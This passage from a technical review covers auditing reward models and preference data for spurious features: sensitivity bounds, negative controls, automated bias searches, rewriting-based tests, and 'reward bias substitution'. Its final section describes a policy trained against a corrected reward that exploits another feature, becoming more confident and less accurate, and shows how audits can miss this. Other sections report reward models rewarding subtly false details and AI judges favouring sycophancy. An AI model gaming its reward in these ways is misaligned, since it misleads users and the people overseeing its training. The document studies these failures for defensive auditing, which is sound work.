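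It is tempting to put the 4 and 2 per cent straight into the formula for omitted-variable bias. Cinelli and Hazlett show that this is wrong even when the hidden feature is unrelated to length. The formula needs the hidden feature's share of what remains after length has explained its part, so 4 per cent becomes 4/96, or 4.2 per cent. The share for choices needs a correction too. If longer answers and more confident answers are both more often correct, then among equally correct answers the longer ones tend to be less confident. Leaving confidence out therefore hides some of length's influence on the judges, and the measured 2 per cent is too low. With d for length's 4 per cent and c for its 2 per cent, the exact bounds are

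R²_D = k · d / (1 − d)

R²_Y ≤ η² · c / (1 − c)

where η = (√k + r) / √(1 − r²) and r² = [ kd / (1 − kd) ] · [ d / (1 − d) ].

When k is 1, r is 0.042 and η is 1.043, so R²_Y is at most 2.2 per cent. The bias is then at most √(0.022 × 0.042/0.958), or about 0.031, on the scale where the estimate is f = 0.1. The table gives the same calculation for stronger features.

| Strength relative to length | Share of leftover variance in correctness | Share of leftover variance in choices | Share of the estimate it could remove |
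|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 4.2% | 2.2% | 31% |
| Twice | 8.3% | 4.5% | 64% |
| Three times | 12.5% | 6.7% | 98% |
| Four times | 16.7% | 9.0% | 134% |

A hidden feature as strong as length would leave most of the effect of correctness in place. One four times as strong could reverse the effect, so that judges slightly preferred incorrect answers once the feature was held fixed. If a hidden feature such as confidence predicted correctness as well as length does but explained four times as much of the judges' choices, it could remove 61 per cent of the estimated effect.

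The shortcut makes little difference here, giving 29 per cent instead of 31 for a feature as strong as length. The error grows when the feature used for comparison is closely tied to correctness. If length explained 20 per cent of the leftover variance in correctness, the shortcut would give a possible loss of 71 per cent and the exact bound 106 per cent, so only the exact bound would show that the whole estimate was at risk. Cinelli, Ferwerda and Hazlett warn in *sensemakr*, a guide to their software, that the shortcut can significantly understate the bias.

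Using a measured feature as a benchmark for hidden ones is useful only if there is some reason to think the hidden ones are no stronger. In the Darfur study, Cinelli and Hazlett used gender as the benchmark. Attackers could see who was a woman and targeted women for sexual violence, but they knew almost nothing else about individual villagers. A confounder as strong as gender would leave 77 per cent of the estimated effect, and one three times as strong would leave 32 per cent. Nobody has a comparable argument for length, and a judge may care much more about whether an answer sounds authoritative than about how long it is.

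After someone has balanced the preference pairs so that longer and shorter answers win equally often, length will explain almost none of the choices. It will then be almost useless as a benchmark for how strong an unmeasured feature could be, so the auditor should take the benchmark from the data as it was before the correction.

### Austen plots

*Sense and Sensitivity Analysis* (Veitch and Zaveri, 2020) shows the comparison in a graph called an Austen plot. The axes show how much a hidden confounder would improve predictions of the treatment and of the outcome. Both are in effect shares of otherwise unexplained variance. The analyst chooses a bias large enough to matter, and a curve marks every combination of the two strengths that would produce it. Each measured feature appears as a dot, which the analyst places by refitting the two prediction models without that feature. If a dot lies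 beyond the curve, a hidden confounder as strong as that feature could produce the bias.

Cinelli and Hazlett draw a similar plot for linear regression. In the running example, the curve for biases just large enough to reduce the estimate to zero passes through 9.5 per cent on both axes. A feature as strong as length falls well inside the curve, one three times as strong lies almost on it, and one four times as strong lies outside. Austen plots extend the idea to any machine-learning model because they need only the model's predictions, but they assume a particular mathematical form for the confounder's influence.

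In a study of blood-pressure drugs, a bias of 2 would have undermined the finding that the treatment worked. Age was the only measured feature strong enough to produce that much bias, so the finding depends on whether a hidden confounder as strong as age is credible. In a study of a programme for premature infants, no group of measured features was strong enough to overturn the estimated effect on IQ.

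Veitch and Zaveri also deleted a measured feature from each of three datasets and compared the bias their model predicted with the actual change in the estimate. The predictions were too high in all three: $987 against $526 for education in a job-training study, 1.91 against 0.53 for age in the blood-pressure study, and 0.75 against 0.63 for socioeconomic variables in the infant study. They suggest that the effects of a real confounder often partly cancel out, for example when both the youngest and the oldest patients avoid a drug. Three deletions are limited evidence, and Veitch and Zaveri recommend the plots only for conclusions that would be obvious to an expert. The method is not precise enough to support a claim that a hidden feature could be at most 90 per cent as strong as age.

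### How many pairs are confounded

Bonvini and Kennedy (2020), in *Sensitivity Analysis via the Proportion of Unmeasured Confounding*, allow any degree of confounding in a fraction ε of cases, whereas benchmarking usually allows for confounding in every case. They assume that the remaining cases are as good as randomised given the measured features. They calculate the range of possible average effects for each ε and report the smallest ε at which the range includes zero.

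They applied this to 5,735 intensive-care patients, some of whom had a catheter inserted into the heart. After adjustment, survival was 3.7 percentage points lower with the catheter, but the range of possible differences included zero once 4.9 per cent of patients could be confounded. A doctor who knows how often surgeons consult an unrecorded test result could judge whether that share is plausible.

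The method can be illustrated with the thousand pairs, ignoring any measured features. Correct answers won 60 per cent of the time, so correctness appears to raise the chance of winning by 20 points. In a confounded pair, nobody knows how the judge would have chosen had the other answer been the correct one. At worst, the judge would always have preferred whichever answer was incorrect when the actual choice leaves that possibility open. This makes the average effect in confounded pairs −40 points, and the overall effect is at least

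0.2 · (1 − ε) − 0.4 · ε = 0.2 − 0.6ε

The bound reaches zero when a third of the pairs are confounded. This threshold relies on Bonvini and Kennedy's assumption that the correct answer is as likely to win in confounded pairs as in the others. The earlier example violates that assumption because its hidden feature always made the judge prefer the correct answer, and there 200 of the 1,000 pairs were enough to explain the result.

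An auditor can read a sample of pairs to estimate how often the two answers differ in a given feature. If only 10 per cent of pairs contain answers that differ noticeably in confidence, confidence alone cannot account for the preference under either assumption. The sample provides no such limit for features the auditor does not think to look for.

### Many weak features acting together

Text has countless features besides length, and comparing hidden influences with one visible feature may mislead if many small ones push in the same direction. A short calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose there are several independent hidden features, each a quarter as strong as length, so that each explains 1 per cent of the leftover variance in correctness and 0.5 per cent in choices. The imbalance of each is proportional to √0.01 and its impact to √0.005, so the bias from each is about

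√0.01 × √0.005 ≈ 0.007

That is 7 per cent of the estimate of 0.1. Omitted-variable bias adds up across features, so 15 such features could remove 106 per cent of the estimate. Together they would explain 15 per cent of the variance in correctness, nearly four times as much as length, although none of them would look important on its own.

The net bias depends on whether the 15 features favour correct or incorrect answers. If each were equally likely to do either, the net bias would typically be about 27 per cent of the estimate, and the chance that all 15 inflated it would be about 1 in 33,000. But the directions are not random. A capable writer's answers are more often correct, and they are also clearer, better organised and more assured, which are all qualities that judges tend to like. However, features that share a cause overlap, so the 15 together would explain less than the sum of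 their separate shares.

The bias formula already covers groups of hidden features, so the objection concerns which measured variables to use for comparison. *Sensitivity Analysis for Clustered Observational Studies* (2025) suggests omitting measured variables in groups as well as singly, and Veitch and Zaveri recommend grouping variables that measure nearly the same thing. If an auditor counts words, sentences and paragraphs, dropping any one count changes little because the other two contain much of the same information.

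The same bounds apply to a group of features. Suppose length, formatting and vocabulary together explain 8 per cent of the leftover variance in correctness and 5 per cent of that in choices. A hidden group as strong as these three could remove 77 per cent of the estimate, while a hidden feature as strong as length alone could remove 31 per cent. The auditor would need a good reason to believe that the hidden features together were no stronger than the measured ones.

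That belief would be easier to defend if chance had determined which features were measured. *An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters* (2025) bases its theory on repeated random draws that divide a universe of variables into observed and unobserved ones. In preference data, though, the measured features are mostly those that a simple program can count. Tone, apparent expertise and quality of explanation are hard to count and may matter more to a reader, so the unmeasured features could well be the stronger group.

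### Benchmarking a description of a whole text

An auditor can describe a text with hundreds of numbers instead of a short list of features. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, by Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, examines what such a description leaves out. It divides each text into focal language, the attribute under study, and non-focal language, everything else. In the running example, correctness would be focal, while tone, layout and vocabulary would be non-focal. No analyst can record non-focal language completely, so the analysis approximates it.

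Two measurable quantities determine how much damage the loss can do:

- **Fidelity, σ²,** is the average squared error in predicting readers' responses from the attribute and the approximation.
- **Overlap, ν²,** is the average squared weight in the comparison, where a text's weight is one over the predicted probability of its actual attribute value.

Lower is better for both, because σ · ν is the scaling factor S in the bounds for machine-learning estimators.

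A richer approximation usually lowers the prediction error σ² but raises ν². If the approximation gives each text a 50 per cent chance of having the attribute, every weight is 2 and ν² is 4. If it predicts whether each text has the attribute with 98 per cent confidence, and is right that often, ν² is about 51, because the few texts where the prediction is wrong get weights of 50. σ² would have to fall almost thirteenfold to offset that increase.

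In experiments with Amazon reviews, Lin and colleagues simulated the "helpful" votes from ten word categories, such as words about the home and internet slang. They treated each category in turn as the focal attribute and gave the estimator two to nine of the others. With more categories, the estimates generally moved closer to the true values, fidelity improved, overlap worsened and robustness values rose.

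However, adding the first few categories often did not help, and going from two to about five brought some estimates no closer to the truth. In a harder version with nonlinear votes, the robustness value for internet slang fell sharply once the estimator was given more than six categories, and the estimate began to move away from the true effect. An auditor therefore cannot assume that each additional measured feature makes the result more reliable.

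The second dataset was Reddit posts by people taking one of two weight-loss drugs, semaglutide or tirzepatide. The outcome was whether the writer had lost more than 5 per cent of their body weight, and a clinical trial supplied the true difference between the drugs. The approximations ranged from simple word lists to embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that a language model uses to represent a text. SenteCon-Empath, which combines a word list with a language model, came closest to the trial result. The two highest robustness values belonged to SenteCon-Empath and a set of seven health-related facts that GPT-3.5 had extracted from each post.

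MPNet, a detailed embedding, had very poor overlap. Compressing it to 200 numbers improved the overlap and moved the estimate inside the trial's confidence interval. But the 95 per cent interval around every estimate included both the trial result and zero, so the data could not establish which approximation was best.

Lin and colleagues then benchmarked the SenteCon-Empath estimate. They removed one relevant word category at a time (movement, science, exercise or healing) and calculated how much each removal reduced explanatory power. Hiding the drug names, body weights and words such as "gain" and "loss" in the posts reduced it much more. Omitted information as influential as any of these would still have left the lower bound on the estimate positive. This bound accounts for omitted language but not for sampling error, so it does not contradict the wide intervals.

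The assumption that nothing outside the text confounds the estimate is less secure for the Reddit posts, because people may not have written down their reasons for taking a particular drug. The method also assumes that the analyst measures the focal attribute accurately. Applying it to preference pairs would require approximating both responses and the prompt, with enough overlap that either response could plausibly have been the correct one.

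### Negative controls

A negative control is a comparison in which the feature under study cannot affect the outcome but hidden confounders still can. If the feature appears to have an effect anyway, that is evidence of confounding, and the size of the apparent effect suggests how strong the confounding is. No published study appears to apply negative controls to the preference pairs behind a reward model, so the three designs below are suggestions.

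One way to estimate the strength of an unmeasured feature is to use questions whose answers the judges could not have known or looked up, such as the date of an obscure local event. Suppose correct answers win 57 per cent of the pairs that judges could check and 55 per cent of those they could not. Something that accompanies correctness, such as tone, must produce the 5 points above chance in the pairs they could not check. If it has the same effect in the pairs they could check, correctness itself accounts for only 2 of the 7 points there. But judges may rely more on tone when they cannot check the facts, in which case 5 points would overstate the confounding in the pairs they could check.

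In the second design, new judges compare the same answers with the factual claims blacked out. If they favour the correct answers, they are responding to features of tone and layout that tend to accompany correctness. The auditor has to make sure that the remaining text does not reveal which answer was right.

The third uses the identity of the language model that wrote each answer. Judges who do not know which model wrote an answer can respond to authorship only through the text. If authorship still helps predict their choices after the auditor has accounted for correctness and all measured features, the judges are responding to something the auditor has not captured. The share of the remaining variance that authorship explains is then a lower bound on R²_Y, apart from sampling error. The uncaptured features may include real quality, but they can still distort the estimate for correctness.

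Passing this kind of placebo test is weaker evidence than failing it. Cinelli and Hazlett say that a null finding may be consistent with no confounding but cannot establish it. For example, confidence might influence judges only on questions they believe they can answer, and a placebo test built from obscure dates would miss that influence.

### Instruments

An instrument is a source of variation in the feature under study that hidden confounders do not influence. Bonvini and Kennedy describe it as an unconfounded variable that is associated with the treatment and affects the outcome only through the treatment. The last condition is the exclusion assumption. In the catheter study, a surgeon's general liking for the procedure might be an instrument, provided that surgeons who like it do not treat their patients differently in other ways.

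With an instrument Z, feature D and outcome Y, the estimated effect is

τ_IV = Cov(Z, Y) / Cov(Z, D)

Fokoué proposes using this formula to estimate how response quality affects human preference, with randomly assigned response templates as the instrument. The templates would constrain format independently of content. Random assignment makes the instrument unconfounded. But the exclusion assumption is hard to accept, because judges can see the format and may like it for its own sake. Templates are better suited to measuring the effect of format.

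Even a small violation can distort the estimate. Suppose a template raises the share of correct answers by 10 percentage points, and being correct raises an answer's chance of winning by 14 points. The template should then raise the win rate by 1.4 points. If its neat layout adds one more point, the formula gives 2.4/10, or 24 points instead of 14. The one-point leak becomes a ten-point error because the formula divides it by the template's small effect on correctness. *Quantifying Omitted Variable Bias in Nonlinear Instrumental Variable Estimators* (2026) extends benchmarking against measured variables to estimates of this kind, which would let an auditor compare a suspected leak with a known feature such as length.

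A random change to the source material would be a more promising instrument for correctness. An auditor could make two copies of a reference page that differ only in one date, then have a language model answer the same question from a randomly assigned copy. The false date should not make the answer less confident, shorter or differently formatted. Nearly every answer would follow its source, so correctness would change a great deal and any leak would be magnified very little. The exclusion assumption would fail if the false date led the model to hedge, which the auditor could partly check by comparing the tone and length of the two sets of answers. This design requires new judgements, as do experiments that directly rewrite a feature of an existing answer, and the result would apply only to the kind of error the auditor planted.

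## Finding unlisted features and testing them by rewriting

Once an auditor has measured a feature, they can add it to the regression alongside length and formatting and no longer need to bound its effect. The difficulty is thinking of the feature. Several recent methods use language models to propose features from examples. Some look for features that distinguish preferred from rejected responses in preference pairs, while others look for features that raise a reward model's score.

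### Features that predict the choices

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) use an embedding model to turn each response into a long list of numbers, then subtract one list from the other within each pair. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild these differences from 32 features, of which only about four are active for each pair. Because so few are active, each feature tends to capture one recognisable difference, such as the use of emoji, and its sign shows which response has more of it. A language model reads five pairs with extreme values of a feature and describes what distinguishes the responses. A logistic regression then estimates how each feature relates to which response was chosen, holding the difference in length fixed.

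Only the last step uses the judges' choices. The earlier steps establish which preferences a dataset could reveal. For example, if the two responses in every pair sound equally confident, no analysis of the choices can show whether judges like confidence.

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets, including Chatbot Arena, HH-RLHF, PRISM and a collection of Reddit comments. In the Chatbot Arena votes, refusing a request was associated with a win rate 31 percentage points lower, and the winning response often complied with a toxic request. In the Community Alignment dataset, emphasising sustainability was associated with a win rate 34 points lower. The examples suggest that sustainability was irrelevant to what the users had asked. Hostility to the subject is an unlikely explanation, because three quarters of those annotators place themselves in the political centre or on the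 left. A reward model trained on these pairs could still learn to penalise responses that emphasise sustainability, even when users ask about it.

Some features had opposite effects in different datasets. Flippant jokes raised the win rate on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but lowered it in HH-RLHF, so pooling the datasets could hide both preferences.

The regressions also indicate how much the search missed. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the features scored 0.672 on average at predicting choices, while a reward model trained on the same kind of data scored 0.766. The features therefore achieved about two thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing. The rest must come from something the 32 features do not capture, which could be quality or bias.

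An auditor of the running example would have to check correctness separately and add it to the regression, because Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers. They did so because correctness may dominate the choices on such questions and embeddings are unlikely to encode it. They acknowledge that their estimates are correlational, but they did show that the refusal feature matters for training. Reversing the recorded choice in the 1,000 pairs where that feature was strongest raised a reward model's accuracy on the safety questions of RewardBench 2, a newer version of RewardBench, from 8.9 to 46.2 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

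*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) looks for patterns that a program can check exactly. A language model reads examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each with a line of code that returns true or false. A second model checks the code against the description and sends faulty versions back for repair. *UNMASK* then merges near-duplicates, runs the remaining patterns on every example, and tests whether each one predicts the label.

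The method was developed for text classifiers and then applied to the six subsets of RewardBench 2, treating each prompt with its chosen and rejected responses as one example. In the Focus subset, nine of the ten leading features concerned properties such as length and formatting, mostly in the rejected responses. Length also predicted the label in Ties (odds ratio 2), as did Markdown headers in Factuality and a teacherly opening in Math. In Safety, apologetic refusals had an odds ratio of 161. Several of these patterns match biases that other researchers had already documented, but the search found them without starting from a list of known biases.

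Ravuru and Srivastava did not test any reward model on these patterns, and their experiments with classifiers show that a model may not use a shortcut present in its training data. They found ten patterns in a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, then had a language model edit out each pattern while preserving the meaning. The edits shifted the predictions of one classifier, BERT, in the expected direction for nine patterns, and those of another, RoBERTa, for only six. One pattern with an odds ratio of 10 in the data did not pass the test for either classifier.

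### Features that raise the score

In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) search a reward model directly for biases. They count an attribute as a bias if adding it raises the reward model's score on average but a separate AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prefers the version without it in more than half of comparisons.

The search covers 20 topics, from Python debugging to dream interpretation. A language model writes the prompts, and six open models answer them. Another model reads several scored answers to the same prompt and suggests attributes that the high-scoring ones share. A rewriter then adds each attribute to existing answers, and the reward model and judge compare the versions. The search keeps the most promising attributes, a language model proposes variations on them, and the cycle repeats. A full run tests 320 attributes per topic.

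For the reward model Skywork-V2-8B, which led RewardBench 2 at the time, one line of descent began with the suggestion that high-scoring answers to prompts about politics contained minor spelling errors. It ended with a feature that people would be unlikely to guess.

| Round | Attribute | Change in reward | How often the judge preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typographical errors | −0.40 | 6% |
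| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0% |
| 2 | Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| 3 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

The first two suggested attributes lowered the score instead of raising it, but variations on them led to one that raised it. For prompts about invented events, the search produced the attribute of a short quotation from a named official, with no citation. Wang and colleagues suspected a broader preference, so they tested adding specific, subtly false details about the event. This raised the score by 2.52 points on average, although the judge preferred such answers only 16 per cent of the time. Because the search had described only a special case of the preference, people need to review its descriptions.

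*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to explain why a reward model scored one response above another. The explainer first learns from explanations that GPT-4o wrote, mostly for pairs from UltraFeedback. It then proposes several explanations for each new pair, such as "restates the user's context". To test each explanation, a rewriter adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation succeeds if adding the behaviour raises the score and removing it lowers the score. Further training makes the explainer more likely to propose explanations that succeed.

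The training helped, but most explanations still failed. For the reward model FsfairX, the best explainer passed both tests 48 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for GPT-4o. By these tests, a plausible explanation of a score is wrong about half the time.

He and colleagues extracted six suspected biases from 50 pairs scored by another reward model, RM-Mistral-7B: padding, polished language, repeating the user's context, broadening the scope, decisive wording and precise statements of uncertainty. Decisive wording, which they illustrate by replacing "can" with "should" in "you can expect around 70% accuracy", is close to the confidence that worried the auditor in the running example. The bias towards precise statements of uncertainty is less obvious, because it suggests that a reward model can favour numerical caveats as well as bold claims.

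He and colleagues then wrote the suspected biases into rejected responses and retrained the reward models on the new pairs. RM-Mistral-7B's accuracy on RewardHackBench, which tests resistance to such tricks, rose from 70.2 to 78.7 per cent. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2 per cent, so most of the gain did not depend on knowing the biases. On JudgeBiasBench, a second test, the new pairs raised accuracy by 5.5 points and the ordinary data raised it by 1.1.

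### Keeping out chance findings

When many features are tested, some will look important by luck. Of 95 features with no effect, about five would pass a test at the 5 per cent level. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, here to about 0.0005, which keeps the chance of one or more false findings below 5 per cent. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false findings among those accepted. With 95 tests and a 5 per cent limit, it would accept at least ten features if the tenth-smallest p-value were below 10 × 0.05/95, or about 0.005.

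Ravuru and Srivastava apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to the discovery half of a split dataset and require each surviving pattern to remain significant on the held-out half, with a large enough odds ratio. Wang and colleagues use the Bonferroni correction on held-out prompts, with rewrites from three different models. They then discard duplicates and harmless attributes by hand and test the rest on prompts not used in the search. Of the 17 candidates in this last test, 10 were significant for both the reward model and the judge.

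Movva and colleagues guard against a different mistake, misnaming a feature. A language model reads 300 new pairs and judges which response in each better fits the feature's description. They keep the feature only if these judgements correlate significantly with the feature's values after a Bonferroni correction, and on average 19.6 of the 32 features pass. This check makes the description trustworthy, but it doesn't test whether the feature's link with the choices is real.

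The filter in *RewardExplainer* is weaker. It keeps explanations that pass the rewriting test and appear unrelated to the quality of a response. If a behaviour had no effect and each score were equally likely to rise or fall, both rewrites would still move the score as predicted a quarter of the time. The rate would be higher if rewriting tended to improve poor answers and worsen good ones. Requiring the same behaviour to pass on many pairs would make these false positives much rarer.

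Even a real feature tends to look stronger than it is in the data used to find it, because it was selected partly by chance. The auditor should therefore estimate its effect on pairs that the search didn't use.

### Why a single rewrite misleads

Three of these methods test a feature by rewriting a response and comparing the reward model's scores for the two versions. This isolates the feature only if the rewrite changes nothing else. A language model asked to make an answer sound hesitant may also correct its spelling and tidy its sentences, and the difference in score then reflects all of those changes.

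Suppose the score is the sum of two parts. The first, g, depends on whether the answer is confident (1) or hesitant (0), together with anything the rewriter never alters, such as the topic. The second, h, depends on everything the rewriter might disturb, written e. Starting from a confident answer, the three scores are:

- **Original:** g(1) + h(e₀)
- **First rewrite, now hesitant:** g(0) + h(e₁)
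- **Second rewrite, confident again:** g(1) + h(e₂)

Subtracting the first rewrite from the original gives

[ g(1) − g(0) ] + [ h(e₀) − h(e₁) ]

The first bracket is the effect of confidence. The second is the effect of the accidental changes, and averaging over more answers won't remove it if the rewriter always tidies. RATE, the method of Reber and colleagues, subtracts the first rewrite from the second instead:

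[ g(1) − g(0) ] + [ h(e₂) − h(e₁) ]

Both texts have now been through the rewriter. If it leaves the same average mark in both directions, the second bracket averages zero.

In an invented example, a reward model gives 0.5 points for confidence and 0.8 for tidy writing, and the rewriter tidies every text it rewrites. Each estimate below is the confident version's score minus the hesitant version's score.

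| Original answer | Original score | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Single-rewrite estimate | RATE estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident, untidy | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.8 | −0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hesitant, untidy | 1.5 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

Rewriting only confident answers would suggest that the reward model penalizes confidence, and rewriting only hesitant ones would exaggerate how much it rewards confidence. The two errors cancel if the dataset contains equal numbers of confident and hesitant answers and the two groups are equally untidy. If the hesitant answers were already tidy, their single-rewrite estimate would be 0.5, and the overall average would be 0.1 instead of 0.5.

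Reber and colleagues deliberately created such an imbalance by adding typos to film reviews that begin with a vowel. The first letter should not affect the score. One review with typos scored −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant, it also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Rewriting it again to begin with a vowel left the score at −5.6. For this review, comparing the original with the first rewrite gives an effect of −2.0 for the vowel, while RATE compares the two rewrites and gives zero. Across the dataset, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero as the typos became more common, while RATE's estimate stayed close to zero.

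The proof that RATE works on average needs two assumptions. The rewriter's accidental changes must follow the same distribution in both directions, and their effect on the score must add to the feature's effect. The first assumption can easily fail when the feature is confidence. If the rewriter adds caveats whenever it makes an answer hesitant and removes them when it makes the answer confident again, and the reward model gives 0.2 points for caveats, RATE returns 0.3 in the example above. This is an error only if the auditor doesn't count caveats as part of sounding hesitant. If the effects don't add, perhaps because typos lower the score of a confident answer more than that of a hesitant one, RATE measures the feature's effect in tidied text, which may differ from its effect in the original answers.

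A simple check is to compare the scores of the original answers with those of their second rewrites. The feature is the same in both, so a shift in the scores reveals accidental changes, though unchanged scores don't prove there were none.

The correction also affects conclusions about reward models in use. For several leading models, Reber and colleagues estimated much larger effects of length when they compared responses with and without an attribute than when they used RATE. One model, from the company NCSOFT, was meant to remove several of FsfairX's biases, including its preference for length. RATE's estimates suggest a smaller improvement than the simple comparison did, and a possible new penalty on complexity.

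Wang and colleagues mostly compare an unedited answer with a single rewrite that adds the attribute, so any general improvement from rewriting would count in the attribute's favour. They told the rewriters to leave existing mistakes alone, and an AI grader gave most pairs 9 or 10 out of 10 for changing little else. Using three rewriters reduces the influence of any one model's habits, but not of habits all three share. The two-way test in *RewardExplainer* gives some protection, because a general improvement would also raise the score when the attribute is removed, and the removal would then fail the test.

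### Where reward models and people disagree

A rewrite can show that a feature raises the score, but people may like the feature too. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) therefore showed the same controlled pairs to reward models and to people. They studied length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, using 100 questions for each. GPT-4o wrote an answer to each question and a version that exaggerated the feature. A second rewrite, as in RATE, produced the plain version for comparison. The human preference for each pair was the majority vote of three people.

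On average, the four reward models disagreed with the majority of people on 39.4 per cent of pairs. For vagueness and jargon, disagreement exceeded 50 per cent, which is worse than chance. Disagreement was lowest for structure, at around 15 per cent. The models preferred the structured version in 89.5 per cent of pairs, but people usually preferred it too. A strong preference in a reward model is therefore weak evidence of a fault until people have judged the same pairs. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) also found biases towards length, sycophancy and overconfidence in five high-quality reward models.

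Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the origin of these preferences in 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data. People had chosen the structured response in 65.5 per cent of pairs where only one was structured, and the response with jargon in 54.4 per cent of pairs where only one used it. They liked jargon less on the controlled pairs than in the training data, perhaps because jargon in natural responses often accompanies expertise. Across the five features, the average correlation with preference on the controlled pairs was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. These results suggest that the preferences came from the training data, but nobody retrained the models on balanced data to confirm it.

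The proposed fix adds new training pairs. When neither response in an existing pair has the feature, GPT-4o adds it to the rejected response, and the reward model learns to still prefer the chosen response. Retraining lowered average disagreement with people from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent and left RewardBench scores almost unchanged.

| Feature | Change in disagreement with people, in percentage points |
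|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 |
| Structure | +4.7 |

The two increases are small enough that, with 100 pairs per feature, they could be due to chance, but one would also expect them from the design. Before retraining, the models already favored structure about as much as people did and sycophancy somewhat less, so there was no excess to remove. In the new pairs, the feature always appears in the losing response, which trains the reward model to penalize the feature itself. Adding the feature to some of the winning responses too would train the model to ignore it. The retraining data in *RewardExplainer* have the same one-sided design.

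### What a search can miss

A search can find only features that its vocabulary can express. Ravuru and Srivastava tested 95 candidate patterns on the part of RewardBench 2 that concerns precise instruction-following, and none survived. They point out that this subset may contain no surface shortcuts, or may contain some that their patterns cannot describe. Condescension, for example, is harder to detect with a line of code than the number of headers. Movva and colleagues found more features with a larger vocabulary. When they allowed 128 features instead of 32 on Community Alignment, the number of distinct, well-described features rose from 24 to 72. Across their datasets, the larger vocabulary did not predict choices any better, so the extra features may matter little on average but still affect choices on particular prompts.

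The sample also limits what a search can find. Wang and colleagues planted three known biases in a reward model, such as a bonus for opening with "Sure", to test the first step of their search. It often suggested the planted biases, even when the bonus was small compared with the random noise they added, but it did worse when nearly all or almost none of the sampled answers had the feature. The triple-space finding began with a single answer that happened to contain a typo. If a feature distinguishes the responses in 2 per cent of pairs, a random sample of 50 pairs, the number *RewardExplainer* used to find its six biases, has a 36 per cent chance of including no example.

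The choice of prompts can hide a preference even in a large sample. Skywork-V2-8B strongly favoured lists when users asked for how-to guides, but showed no such preference across a broad mixture of prompts. Wang and colleagues found candidate biases in only 7 of their 20 topics and do not conclude that the other 13 are free of bias. The sensitivity bounds still apply to any features a search misses, and the features it finds may be better benchmarks for those bounds than length is.

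A search that relies on an AI judge will also overlook any bias that the judge shares with the reward model. This is a practical concern for sycophancy, because the three AI evaluators that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested preferred the sycophantic answer in roughly 75 to 85 per cent of pairs, compared with about 50 per cent for people. An AI judge can also flag reasonable behaviour. The 17 candidates from Wang and colleagues' search include advising a user distressed by a conspiracy theory to speak to a mental health professional, which many people would consider good advice.

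Some discovered features are rewarded for good reason. He et al. found that RM-Mistral-7B favours direct answers and explanations in ordered steps, both of which can make a response more useful. Even the suspected bias towards precisely stated uncertainty is a fault only when the numbers are unfounded. In the Safety subset of RewardBench 2, refusing may be the right response to a dangerous request. Ravuru and Srivastava had the same problem with film reviews, where the words that best predicted a positive label were the ones that expressed a positive opinion.

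Asking people to compare controlled pairs helps separate such features from spurious ones, but their votes are not the true reward either. Chatbot Arena voters who marked down refusals often chose toxic answers instead. To judge a feature like refusal, the auditor needs a standard that does not come from the votes, such as a written safety policy or, for factual claims, a reference source.

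## Why removing one bias can move exploitation to another

A policy trained against a corrected reward may exploit a feature that the correction didn't target. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. In one of their training runs, a length penalty made the policy's answers shorter but also more confident and less accurate. Their theory explains how this can happen and why checks on the audit distribution miss it.

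### Why an audit of the corrected feature passes

The theory measures a reward model's dependence on each feature with a regression. An auditor records features φ₁ to φ_K (length, confidence and so on) for every response in the audit distribution, then finds the weights that best predict the score r:

r = g₁φ₁ + g₂φ₂ + … + g_Kφ_K + r⊥

The remainder r⊥ is uncorrelated with every feature. The weights are called the linear reliance of the reward on the features. In matrix form they are g = (E[ΦΦᵀ])⁻¹ E[Φr], where Φ is the list of features and the averages run over the audit distribution. To remove length, φ₁, the simplest correction subtracts its term:

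r′ = r − g₁φ₁

If the auditor repeats the regression on r′, the remainder is unchanged and still uncorrelated with every feature, so the new weights are 0, g₂, …, g_K. The audit therefore shows no reliance on length and no change in reliance on the other features. The result would be the same whatever happened to the policy, because the check uses the same data that set the size of the correction.

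The audit also passes when the list of features is incomplete. Suppose a reward model gives one point per standard deviation each for length, confidence and accuracy. In the audit data, length has a correlation of −0.5 with confidence and 0.3 with accuracy. An auditor who records only length will estimate its weight as 1 − 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, which is omitted-variable bias again. Subtracting 0.8 points per standard deviation of length leaves a bonus of 0.2, but the corrected score is uncorrelated with length in the audit data.

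Pooling responses to different prompts can also mislead. If hard questions attract long answers, part of the estimated weight on length reflects differences between prompts. A policy can only choose among responses to the prompt it receives, so it can't exploit those differences. Lamparth and colleagues therefore recommend subtracting each prompt's average before running the regression.

### The possible outcomes

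The theory classifies a correction by comparing two policies, one optimised against the original reward and one against the corrected reward, with the same reference policy and the same β. It uses two measurements:

- **Change in true reward, ΔJ:** the average true reward of the second policy minus that of the first.
- **Off-target drift, Δⱼ:** the same difference for the average level of each spurious feature that the correction did not target.

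| True reward | No other spurious feature changes | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful correction | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

A contaminated success is easy to mistake for a clean one because the policy does improve while a second feature shifts unnoticed. "No effect" means no change in true reward or the untargeted features. The responses may still have become shorter, which some users would welcome.

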